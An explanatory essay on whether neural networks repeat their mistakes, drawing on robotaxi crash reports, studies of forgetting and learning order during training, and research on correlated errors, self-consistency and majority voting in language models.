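# Whether trained neural networks repeat their errors, and which failure modes persist

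## The claim that networks do not repeat mistakes

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. Because developers can retrain a network after it fails, many people conclude that it, unlike a person, makes each mistake only once.

The best-known statements of this belief concern self-driving cars. Fehrenbacher (2015), in *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*, quoted Elon Musk as saying of Tesla's fleet, "When one car learns something, they all learn it." The robotaxi company Waymo (2023) described its software updates as working "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". The self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton gave the most explicit version in Robohub's *The paradox on robocar accidents* (2018), writing that once a team finds the cause of a mistake, fixes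 it and updates the software, that particular mistake "will generally never happen again." Human drivers, by contrast, keep misjudging left turns no matter how many others have done so before. The roboticist Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's self-driving car program before it became Waymo, made a smaller claim in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Sebastian Thrun*, saying only that the car with which a Stanford team won a desert race in 2005 had learned partly from its own mistakes.

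Templeton's claim holds only "generally", and one exception is a car that a neural network drives alone, from sensor data to steering. After an accident, its makers would retrain the network so that it never made that precise mistake again, but Templeton conceded that the retraining might be very narrow. This exception seemed minor in 2018, when only smaller teams were trying the approach and larger ones used networks mainly for perception. It matters more now. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model that training can adjust from end to end, although Waymo keeps some structured intermediate outputs so that it can check the driving. Chatbots are even less like the hand-repaired software that Templeton mostly had in mind.

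The safety record of self-driving cars gives the belief some support. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent US group, had found Waymo vehicles in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, including very bad ones. But a crash rate measures how often a car errs, and a car that rarely errs could still repeat the same few mistakes.

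### How training changes a network, and why use does not

A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and computes other numbers from them, such as the probability that the vehicle ahead is standing still. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each signal from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and that training moves them toward values that produce useful behavior. Thrun gave the example of a beginners' exercise in finding lane markings. Students used to write rules about what counts as a white line. Now they label an hour of driving by hand, and training finds weights that reproduce the labels.

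To do that, the procedure needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and this measure is the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the network gave the right answer a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The procedure averages the loss over many examples and then works out, for every weight, the slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent is the rule that moves each weight a little way against its slope:

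new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Training repeats this step a great many times on different batches of examples.

A network can repeat a mistake even after training lowers its loss on that example. If a network choosing between "moving" and "stopped" raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss drops from 2.3 to 0.9, but the network still picks the wrong answer. A training step on one example also changes the outputs for others, because all examples share the same weights. For a small step on example A, the loss on example B changes by roughly −η times the sum, over all weights, of A's slope multiplied by B's slope. If the sum is positive, the step also lowers B's loss; if it is negative, B's loss rises, and if it is near zero, B's loss barely changes.

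Riemer and Peter (2025) point out in *AI doesn't really 'learn'* that systems such as ChatGPT learn during training, before release, and not while people are using them, so the model stays the same until its developers train it again.

The context does vary in use. It is the text a language model receives as input while it answers, including its own earlier output. From the context, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program running the model usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next, even though the weights are identical.

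A user who tells a chatbot that it is wrong adds a sentence to the context. Later answers in that conversation may improve, but a new conversation starts without the sentence. Some products have a memory feature, which Riemer and Peter describe as a separate database of notes that the software inserts into the user's later prompts without the user seeing them. Other users get the same weights that produced the error, without those notes.

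Some researchers regard this as a serious gap. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, said in an interview that models have no very good mechanism for updating their internal knowledge after a failure (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*). The missing ability is called continual learning. Transformer reported in January 2026, however, that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution within the year.

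### One bus and the next

In March 2023 a driverless Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has a joint in the middle. According to the company's filing with the US road safety regulator (Cruise, 2023), the software kept predicting the bus's motion from its front section after that section had gone out of view. It computed that the bus was still moving forward, and the car began to brake too late.

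A repeat of an instance is the same wrong output on the same input. Engineers would see one if they fed the recorded sensor data from that crash into the same software and it braked late again. In a repeat of a kind, the cause of an earlier error produces a wrong output on a new input. This would happen if another car with this software followed a different articulated bus on a different street, lost sight of the bus's front half and braked too late.

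Whether two errors are of the same kind depends on their cause, not their outcome. Seven years earlier, a Google car touched the side of a passing bus in Mountain View, California. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the car's software detected the bus correctly but wrongly predicted that it would yield. Both crashes involved a bus, but they had different causes, so the second did not repeat the first.

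If the claim is about exact instances, it is almost trivially true of self-driving cars, because a street never presents exactly the same input twice. Even small differences can matter. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* notes that the time of day can greatly change how a car drives itself along a given road, possibly because the sun is at another angle. Passengers care more about whether the car repeats the same kind of mistake. Chatbots do receive exactly the same input repeatedly, since thousands of people can type the same question. Because their answers are sampled, the issue is how often the wrong answer recurs.

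To say whether a network has repeated a kind of mistake, someone has to decide how broadly to describe the cause. In Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*, chief executive Kyle Vogt described it narrowly. The crash required a particular position of the vehicles, a particular speed, and a bus that slowed within a few seconds of its front half disappearing from view. Simulations showed that a collision was extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. In the filing, Cruise also described the risk broadly, as inaccurate prediction of how articulated vehicles move. A still broader description would include every partly hidden vehicle. The company's assurance that "this scenario would not recur" after the update refers to the narrow description. The Robot Report made the same distinction, saying that tests indicated the specific issue would not come back, while the update was meant to improve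 driving near articulated vehicles in general. Replaying the crash can settle the narrow claim, but testing the broad one requires many new encounters with buses.

### Five premises

For a network to stop making a mistake, in the sense that matters to passengers and users, five things have to be true.

1. Someone or something notices the error.
2. The error enters training, with the right answer attached.
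3. The update corrects that case.
4. The correction covers other cases with the same cause.
5. Later updates leave the correction in place.

Errors are easy to notice when they cause a crash. Robotaxis record their sensor data, and Templeton expected the circumstances of their accidents to remain on the public record. Companies also look for less obvious errors, and Waymo has an automated "Critic" that evaluates driving and supplies feedback for training. Errors without consequences are much easier to miss. Templeton observed that perception networks tend to fail intermittently, overlooking an object in one video frame and detecting it in a later one, so a car may briefly misjudge a bus and still stop in time. A chatbot's false statement may also go unnoticed if the reader believes it.

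Errors can also be used in training, at least for cars. Fehrenbacher described how Tesla's cars send their data over a wireless connection, and how Tesla uses it to train its algorithms, tests the result and puts it into later software. Nothing passes directly from one car to another, and people and company systems determine what data to collect and when to retrain. A 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, summarized in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, treats this dependence on human experts as a central limit of current AI. The data also tends to stay within the company. Templeton hoped that all teams would learn something from each public accident, but noted that developers guard their hard-won test data, and that a 2016 US provision for sharing sensor data on significant incidents was gone from the 2017 proposal.

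The claim is best supported on whether an update corrects the case it was meant for, because engineers can check. After very heavy fog caused trouble for its cars in one San Francisco neighborhood, Waymo ran the scenario on newer software and found that the car would now get through. This is also evidence against part of Templeton's own list of exceptions, which included seeing in fog among the things "that can't be fixed". But an update can still fail to correct its target. Training lowers an average over a huge number of examples, and one rare case has little weight in it unless developers give it more. Sometimes the input lacks the necessary information, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, noted that a software fix had not always resolved the company's problems, and Waymo's record with school buses is one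 example.

The claim depends mostly on whether correcting one error also prevents similar ones. There is good reason to expect this, since networks are meant to generalize from examples to new inputs. Developers also try to prevent whole classes of error. After the 2016 bus collision, Google's engineers reviewed the incident and thousands of variations on it in simulation, then adjusted the software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles yield less often than cars. Templeton likewise wrote that retraining after a perception error should ideally be extensive enough to avoid related errors. But he argued in the same essay that when a system fails to detect something on the road, the failure usually reveals little about other detection failures, because they have similar consequences but different causes. If so, each repair removes only one of many small causes. Thrun, speaking when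 robotaxis still carried safety drivers, said a team could in a weekend build a car that handles 90% of everyday driving problems, and in a month one that handles 99%, but would then face an enormous variety of rare situations.

Whether a driving system has repeated a mistake can depend on how broadly the mistake is described. In 2023 Waymo listed broken traffic lights at several major San Francisco intersections among the experiences that had already improved its driving. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that a later power outage knocked out signals and cellular networks in the city, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo trains its cars to call for remote guidance at a dead traffic light. The problem came back if it is described as trouble at dead lights, but perhaps not if it is described as a car's handling of a single dead light, because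 a citywide outage is a different test. Estimating how often a failure will recur avoids some of this dispute over descriptions. After reviewing a different type of collision in the autumn of 2023, Cruise (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, rather than promising that the scenario was gone.

Last, the correction has to last through later updates. In conventional software, a repaired line of code stays repaired until somebody edits it, and careful teams test every new version against each old failure. Network developers can run such tests too, but they cannot protect a correction by leaving one piece of code alone, because the correction is spread over weights that the next round of training will change. *Transformer* describes the extreme form, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what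 a network could do before. Updates can introduce faults in conventional software too. The flaw behind Cruise's bus crash came with a release on January 12, 2023, about ten weeks before the collision.

Mark Dionne, a reader of Templeton's blog, raised this objection in March 2018. He wrote that retraining a "black box" network is not like fixing a bug, because a team can re-run millions of saved scenarios and still be unable to prove that no new faults have appeared. Templeton replied that classifiers have precision (the share of their detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that they detect) rather than bugs, and that hard work can keep both numbers rising. That is a fair description of progress, but with it he gives up the original claim. If recall on a test set of 1,000 buses rises from 99.0% to 99.2%, the number of missed buses falls from ten to eight, but the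 old version may have detected all eight of those.

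## Mistakes made, corrected and made again during training

A retrained network can lose old mistakes and pick up new ones, such as missing buses that its predecessor detected. The same thing happens within a single training run. A network usually goes through its training examples many times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. The network can classify an image correctly in one epoch, incorrectly in the next, and correctly again later, even though the image's label never changes.

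### Why correcting one example can break another

A small step on example A changes the loss on example B by roughly −η times the dot product of their gradients, which is the sum of the products of their slopes. This formula leaves out terms of order η², as *Stiffness* (2019) shows, so it is accurate only for small steps. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) calls a positive dot product "transfer" and a negative one "interference". The dot product is the same in either order, so if a small step on A harms B, a small step on B also harms A. A and B can also be whole tasks, as *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) points out, and interference between tasks is how training a finished model on something new can make it lose old skills.

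A model with two weights is enough to show this. Its output is the sum of its two inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, and its answer is the sign of the output. The loss is half the squared difference between output and target. Example A has inputs (1, 1) and target +1, and example B has inputs (1, 0) and target −1. With starting weights of (−0.1, 0), the output is −0.1 for both examples, so the model gets B right and A wrong.

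For this loss, an example's gradient is its output minus its target, multiplied by its inputs. That gives (−1.1, −1.1) for A and (0.9, 0) for B, with a dot product of −0.99. At a step size of 0.5, the formula predicts that a step on A will raise B's loss by about 0.50. The step moves the weights to (0.45, 0.55), which makes A's output exactly 1 but B's output 0.45, which has the wrong sign. B's loss rises from 0.41 to 1.05, an increase of 0.65, which is more than predicted because the step is large enough for the η² term to matter.

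A step on B then moves the weights to (−0.275, 0.55), and both signs are right. The next step on A breaks B again:

| Step | Weights | Output for A (target +1) | Output for B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−0.1, 0) | −0.1, wrong | −0.1, right |
| On A | (0.45, 0.55) | 1.0, right | 0.45, wrong |
| On B | (−0.275, 0.55) | 0.275, right | −0.275, right |
| On A | (0.0875, 0.9125) | 1.0, right | 0.0875, wrong |
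| On B | (−0.456, 0.9125) | 0.456, right | −0.456, right |
| On A | (−0.184, 1.184) | 1.0, right | −0.184, right |

If the steps keep alternating, both signs stay correct from here, and the weights approach (−1, 2), which would hit both targets exactly, even though B went wrong twice along the way. The conflict was temporary because the second weight lets the model treat A and B differently. With only the first weight, the two outputs would always be equal, so correcting one example would always make the other wrong.

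In a real network, the gradients change as the weights do, so two examples that interfere with each other may later stop. The connection between them seems fairly durable, though. In an experiment with handwritten digits, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that a gradient-based measure of the similarity between two examples stayed relatively stable throughout training.

### Forgetting events

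Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) conducted the founding study of how often such reversals happen, *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*. They defined a forgetting event as a training example going from correctly classified to misclassified between one training step and the next. Checking every example after every step would have taken too much computation, so they checked each one only when it appeared in a batch. Their counts are therefore lower bounds, since an example could be forgotten and relearned between checks. They called an example unforgettable if the network learned it and never misclassified it afterwards.

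The experiments used three sets of images: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits; permuted MNIST, which contains the same digits with the pixels scrambled in one fixed way; and CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and trucks. The networks were good for the time, misclassifying 0.8% of new images on MNIST and about 4% on CIFAR-10. Across five training runs with different random starting points, 91.7% of the MNIST examples were unforgettable every time, meaning that once the network got them right, it never got them wrong again during training. The share was 75.3% for permuted MNIST and only 31.3% for CIFAR-10.

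The network repeatedly learned to classify some photographs correctly and then got them wrong again. When Toneva and colleagues shuffled the weight updates so that they no longer moved the weights in a useful direction, the network forgot examples at most twice, and usually never, so random changes to the weights alone don't explain the repeated errors. The same examples also tended to be forgotten most often in each run, with a correlation of 0.89 between the counts from different runs. The more often the network forgot an image, the wider the margin by which it tended to misclassify it, so these images were mostly not near ties.

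The unforgettable photographs were easy to recognize, such as a plane against a clear sky. The most forgotten ones were odd or ambiguous, such as a truck on a brown background. To test whether being atypical caused the forgetting, the researchers gave random new labels to 20% of the CIFAR-10 images. The relabeled images were forgotten the most, and far more than the same images with their original labels. None of them was unforgettable.

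This is consistent with how gradient steps on one image affect the network's predictions for others. Steps on thousands of other planes help the network classify a typical plane, while steps on other images give little help with an odd truck and do some harm. In another experiment that supports this reading, they trained a network alternately on 5,000 unforgettable photographs and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once. Training on the forgettable group barely lowered its accuracy on the unforgettable group, but training on the unforgettable group made it lose much of what it had learned about the forgettable one.

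A network might not need its unforgettable examples if other examples support them. Toneva and colleagues removed examples from the training set, starting with the least forgotten, and trained a new network from scratch on the rest. They could remove 30% of CIFAR-10 with no real loss of accuracy on new images, and 35% while losing less than 0.2 percentage points. When they removed images at random, accuracy fell quickly. They could remove about 50% of permuted MNIST and 80% of MNIST. Removing 5,000 frequently forgotten photographs generally reduced accuracy more than removing 5,000 rarely forgotten ones, except among the most frequently forgotten, some of which seemed to make the network worse. The researchers suspected that these were outliers or had wrong labels.

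A high forgetting count can mark an example that is very important for training or one that would be better removed. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues criticize such measures in general for not distinguishing between examples that are hard for different reasons. An engineer who sees a network repeatedly forget the same example cannot tell from the count alone whether to add more data like it or correct its label.

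### A shared learning order

Networks also tend to correct their mistakes in the same order. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network 100 times, for one epoch each, from different random starting weights. On real images, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. On random data, examples differed much less in how often the network got them right.

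In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained many copies of the same network design and computed, for each example at each epoch, the share of copies that classified it correctly. For most examples, either nearly all copies were right or nearly all were wrong. If the copies had learned independently, these shares would have clustered around the average accuracy, so at 60% accuracy, about 60% of the copies would have classified a typical example correctly. As training continued, examples moved from almost always wrong to almost always right, often within a short time. This pattern appeared in 27 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and in 100 copies of a text classifier that guessed which programming language a question was about.

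Networks of different designs learned images in a similar order too. Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by how early and how reliably networks learned it. Scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks correlated at 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another modern design, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, even though AlexNet made nearly twice as many errors. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then harder ones. Networks trained on different random portions of a dataset also learned to classify the same test images in nearly the same order.

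The pattern did not hold in some artificial cases. Networks learned examples in different orders when they had to sort computer-generated striped patches into 12 overlapping classes, separate points from two heavily overlapping bell-shaped distributions, or classify real photographs with random labels. The order also depends on the learning method. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers and is not a neural network, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. The common order therefore seems to come from the combination of neural networks and natural data. Hacohen and colleagues found no real dataset without it, but they could not explain what makes one image easier to learn than another.

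They also reported that once a network classified an example correctly, it rarely misclassified it after further training. This is compatible with the finding that most CIFAR-10 photographs are forgettable, because Toneva and colleagues counted an image as forgettable if the network got it wrong even once after learning it, in any of five runs. If a learned image had a 0.5% chance of being misclassified in each epoch, independently, it would have a 63% chance of being misclassified at least once in 200 epochs, the length of the CIFAR-10 runs.

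### Zero training errors

With enough training, a network can stop making any mistakes on its training examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10 until this happened. One of them, with about 1.6 million weights and none of the usual measures against overfitting, classified every training image correctly but still got about one in seven new images wrong (85.75% accuracy).

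The researchers then gave every training image a random label, so the labels no longer had anything to do with what the images showed. The same network again reached 100% on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on new images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. It had memorized the training labels without learning a rule that worked on other images. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. When the researchers randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted their training sets perfectly, but the error rate on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

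A network with a perfect training score may therefore perform well on new cases, do no better than guessing, or fall anywhere in between. This result upset a standard explanation of why networks generalize, which was that they could represent only simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, if this were true, networks trained on random labels should have made many training errors. Correcting a network until it no longer repeats any error on the same example may do little to prevent the same kinds of error on new examples. If a company trains a new version on recordings of past failures and then tests it on those recordings, the new version may pass simply because it memorized them.

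Networks trained on partly mislabeled data often first give the true answer for the mislabeled examples and only later learn the false one. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that this happens even in a simple linear model. At first, the gradients of the correctly labeled examples dominate and move the model toward the true rule. As the model fits those examples, their gradients shrink. Most of the remaining gradient then comes from the mislabeled examples, and the model learns their false labels.

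Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, observed the same sequence in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained one on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabeled sums, even though it had never been shown their correct answers. After about 5,000 steps it started switching to the false answers, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them while still adding new pairs of numbers correctly.

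The model often still calculated the correct digit. When Du and colleagues read out a prediction from the third of its four layers, it matched the true first digit for about half of the mislabeled sums and the false one for about a tenth. In the last layer, the prediction was almost always the false digit. In this case, memorizing errors did little harm elsewhere because the model added a small adjustment on top of its method for addition. The researchers expected this approach to fail if a much larger share of the labels were wrong.

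In the arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones. They reached 100% accuracy on the training set early, but their accuracy on new problems improved substantially only much later. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Stopping training early would have kept Du's model from learning false sums, but where grokking occurs, it could leave a model that has memorized its examples and learned little else.

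### Forgetting and learning order in language models

Forgetting events are harder to count during a language model's pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The model usually sees most of that text only once or a few times, so there are few chances to check whether it has forgotten something. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have instead measured interference directly, tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), or compared the order in which models acquire skills.

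Interference is strong in pretraining. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied models with 14 million to 472 million weights and tracked the loss on individual tokens. They measured how far improvements on some tokens cancel against deterioration on others:

interference = 1 − |sum of all changes in loss| ÷ sum of the sizes of those changes

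The result is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 if improvements and setbacks cancel completely. Early in training, just as overall progress slowed sharply, it rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.5, 75 of every 100 units of change in loss are improvements and 25 are setbacks. At 0.95, the split is 52.5 to 47.5. This increase in cancellation cut net progress tenfold, while the shrinking size of the changes cut it only by a factor of 1.5. After the slowdown, the predictions of the formula for the effect of one small step correlated almost perfectly with the actual changes. Larger models had less cancellation, possibly because more weights give examples more ways to avoid conflict, as the second weight did for A and B. A rise in loss does not always mean forgetting, however, because the right token may lose some probability and still be the model's top prediction.

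In later training, models can start failing problems they had previously solved. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights on mathematics problems and tested eight checkpoints from each run. They always took the model's most likely next token, so the reversals did not come from random sampling. One 7-billion-weight model ended with 73.8% of the questions right on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It had solved 89.6% at one or more checkpoints, so it had solved and then lost 15.8% of the questions. These were test questions rather than training examples, so the model lost an ability it had picked up from other problems.

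Across all models and tests, the share of questions solved and then lost ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. The highest figure is misleading because it comes from GPQA, a science test with four answer options per question. A model that guessed independently at each of eight checkpoints would get 90% of those questions right at least once. The mathematics results are better evidence because lucky guesses are much less likely. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, Li and colleagues found that drawing 64 answers from all eight checkpoints, instead of only the last one, raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points. Earlier checkpoints could evidently still produce some of the lost solutions readily.

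Different language models also learn in a fairly similar order, at least for broad skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 91 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running". For each pair of models, they compared the order in which the tasks reached a fixed accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and was never below 0.64. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. Agreement dropped substantially when the researchers instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score. They argue that this is a poor measure, because a weak model can reach most of a very low best score without being able to do the task. Their argument is reasonable, but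 the strong agreement depends on which definition of "learned" is used.

Other studies found similar regularity with different methods. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 checkpoints from three types of network. In all three, predictions came to follow the frequencies of longer and longer word sequences as training went on. When *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied the order of the training text, models went through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in them. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs at five model sizes and found highly consistent development, apart from a few outliers. Learning failed altogether in one outlier, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language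 Model Pretraining* (2026) found that different parts of the training data mattered in that run than in the others.

Chance plays a part in which pieces of text a model retains. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses language models could reproduce from memory during training. The models kept forgetting some addresses and memorizing others. Some forgotten addresses came back at later checkpoints when new training text shared a sequence of tokens with them. The addresses a released model can reproduce may therefore depend partly on which checkpoint its developers choose.

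## The same wrong answer from one model and from many

A language model's answers are sampled, so asking the same question again can correct an error. On some questions, though, almost every sample contains the same error, and the answer has to be checked against a different model's. This helps only if the other model doesn't fail on the same questions.

### One model asked repeatedly

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same every time the model answers the question. For each question, they recorded the model's greedy answer, produced by always taking the most likely next token, and then sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities. If all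 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, they counted the error as self-consistent. They counted any other wrong greedy answer as an inconsistent error.

Requiring the same wrong answer 15 times in a row is a strict test. A wrong answer with a 0.95 probability on each draw has only a 46% chance of appearing all 15 times, and one with a 0.9 probability has a 21% chance. Many errors in the inconsistent group may therefore recur on most tries.

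Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors, where a model is wrong in the same way every time, stayed about the same or rose slightly. The larger models were therefore right more often, but a larger share of their errors were self-consistent. These models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

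Self-consistent errors are also hard to detect. Semantic entropy, a popular detector, samples several answers and uses disagreement among them as a sign of error. Tan and colleagues scored detectors by the probability that they rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This follows largely from the definition, since a self-consistent error never varies between samples. Some right answers do vary, so the detector can rate them as more suspicious than the errors.

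The results for other detectors are more informative because the definition does not rule out their success. A small classifier that read the model's internal activity scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. Adding a classifier that read a second model's internal activity as it processed the same answer raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model's activity evidently contained information about the error that was missing from the first model's.

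A model can also consistently approve its own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models to produce something that met a condition and then judge whether it did. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer it. The researchers gave ten models a set of such tests and compared their scores with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more often also made more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. An increase of 0.1 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake.

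This result comes from comparing only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The link across models was also much weaker after excluding one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges that reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. The study is observational, so it does not show that making a model more consistent would cause mistakes. But it gives a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own answer as independent confirmation.

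### What voting can and cannot correct

Majority voting is a common way to reduce errors: a program asks the model several times and keeps the most frequent answer. Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The probability that at least 8 of 15 samples are right is

Σ C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15−k), for k from 8 to 15, ≈ 0.79

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are right. Voting therefore raises accuracy on this question from 60% to 79%. If the wrong answer instead has probability 0.95, a single sample is still right one time in 20, but a majority of 15 is right less than once in five million. Voting has then entrenched the error by removing the occasional right answer.

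You cannot predict from a model's average accuracy alone whether a majority vote over its samples will help or hurt. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, and only one wrong answer is possible for each question. A single sample is right 60% of the time on average. A majority vote over 15 samples gets nearly all of the first half right but only 5% of the second, so accuracy falls to about 52.5%.

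In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) give the general rule that, as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most likely answer. They tested 13 models with 3 billion to 20 billion weights. On a set of school mathematics problems, one sample was right 34.3% of the time. At least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the problems, but voting captured almost none of that difference.

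The models were told to answer before explaining, which kept accuracy low. When they could see earlier answers and revise their own over two more rounds, accuracy on these problems rose to about 62%. The gain was almost the same whether a model saw one other sample or 29. Fortuna and Bertalanič think much of the gain came from the chance to reason before answering.

Like voting, averaging more samples from one model cannot remove an error that the samples share. When the models estimated quantities such as populations, about 87% of the squared error came from a bias that all of a model's samples shared on a given question.

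The formula for the effective number of votes expresses this loss:

effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of samples and ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), an analysis of attempts at competition mathematics, gives an example in which ρ is 0.3 and eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent votes. Even an unlimited number would be worth 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. Assigning a different strategy to each attempt, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, did not solve the problem of correlated errors.

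The samples do not influence one another, so their errors correlate only because some questions are harder for the model than others. The correlation, ρ, is the variance across questions in the model's probability of answering correctly, divided by average accuracy × (1 − average accuracy). For the model that was right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the rest, ρ is 0.09 ÷ 0.24, or 0.375.

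### Whether two models fail on the same inputs

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, two models agree on an input if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of inputs. If they instead agree on 90%, κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. On 1,000 inputs, each model makes 100 errors. They would share 10 of these by chance, but they share 50 if they agree on 90% of inputs.

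Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. On three types of altered image (line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures combining one object's shape with another's texture), the networks' errors matched each other's more closely than people's errors matched each other's. The highest agreement (κ = 0.793) was between two networks of different designs, with 121 and 18 layers. On the images with mismatched textures, κ averaged 0.331 between people but was only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people.

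These networks had similar training and date from 2020 or earlier, so the gap between networks and people may have changed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, cite an early sign of this, a 2021 finding that networks trained on more data made more humanlike errors. They also criticize the measure for counting two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

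### Copies of the same network

Copies of one network design have the most in common. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 photographs 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the examples and the random alterations made to the images during training. Replicating earlier work, he found that changing a single bit of the starting weights could produce as much variation as a new seed, depending on how long training lasted.

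The copies averaged 94.42% accuracy on 10,000 test images, and some exceeded 95%. Those high scores were mostly luck. The quarter of copies that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half.

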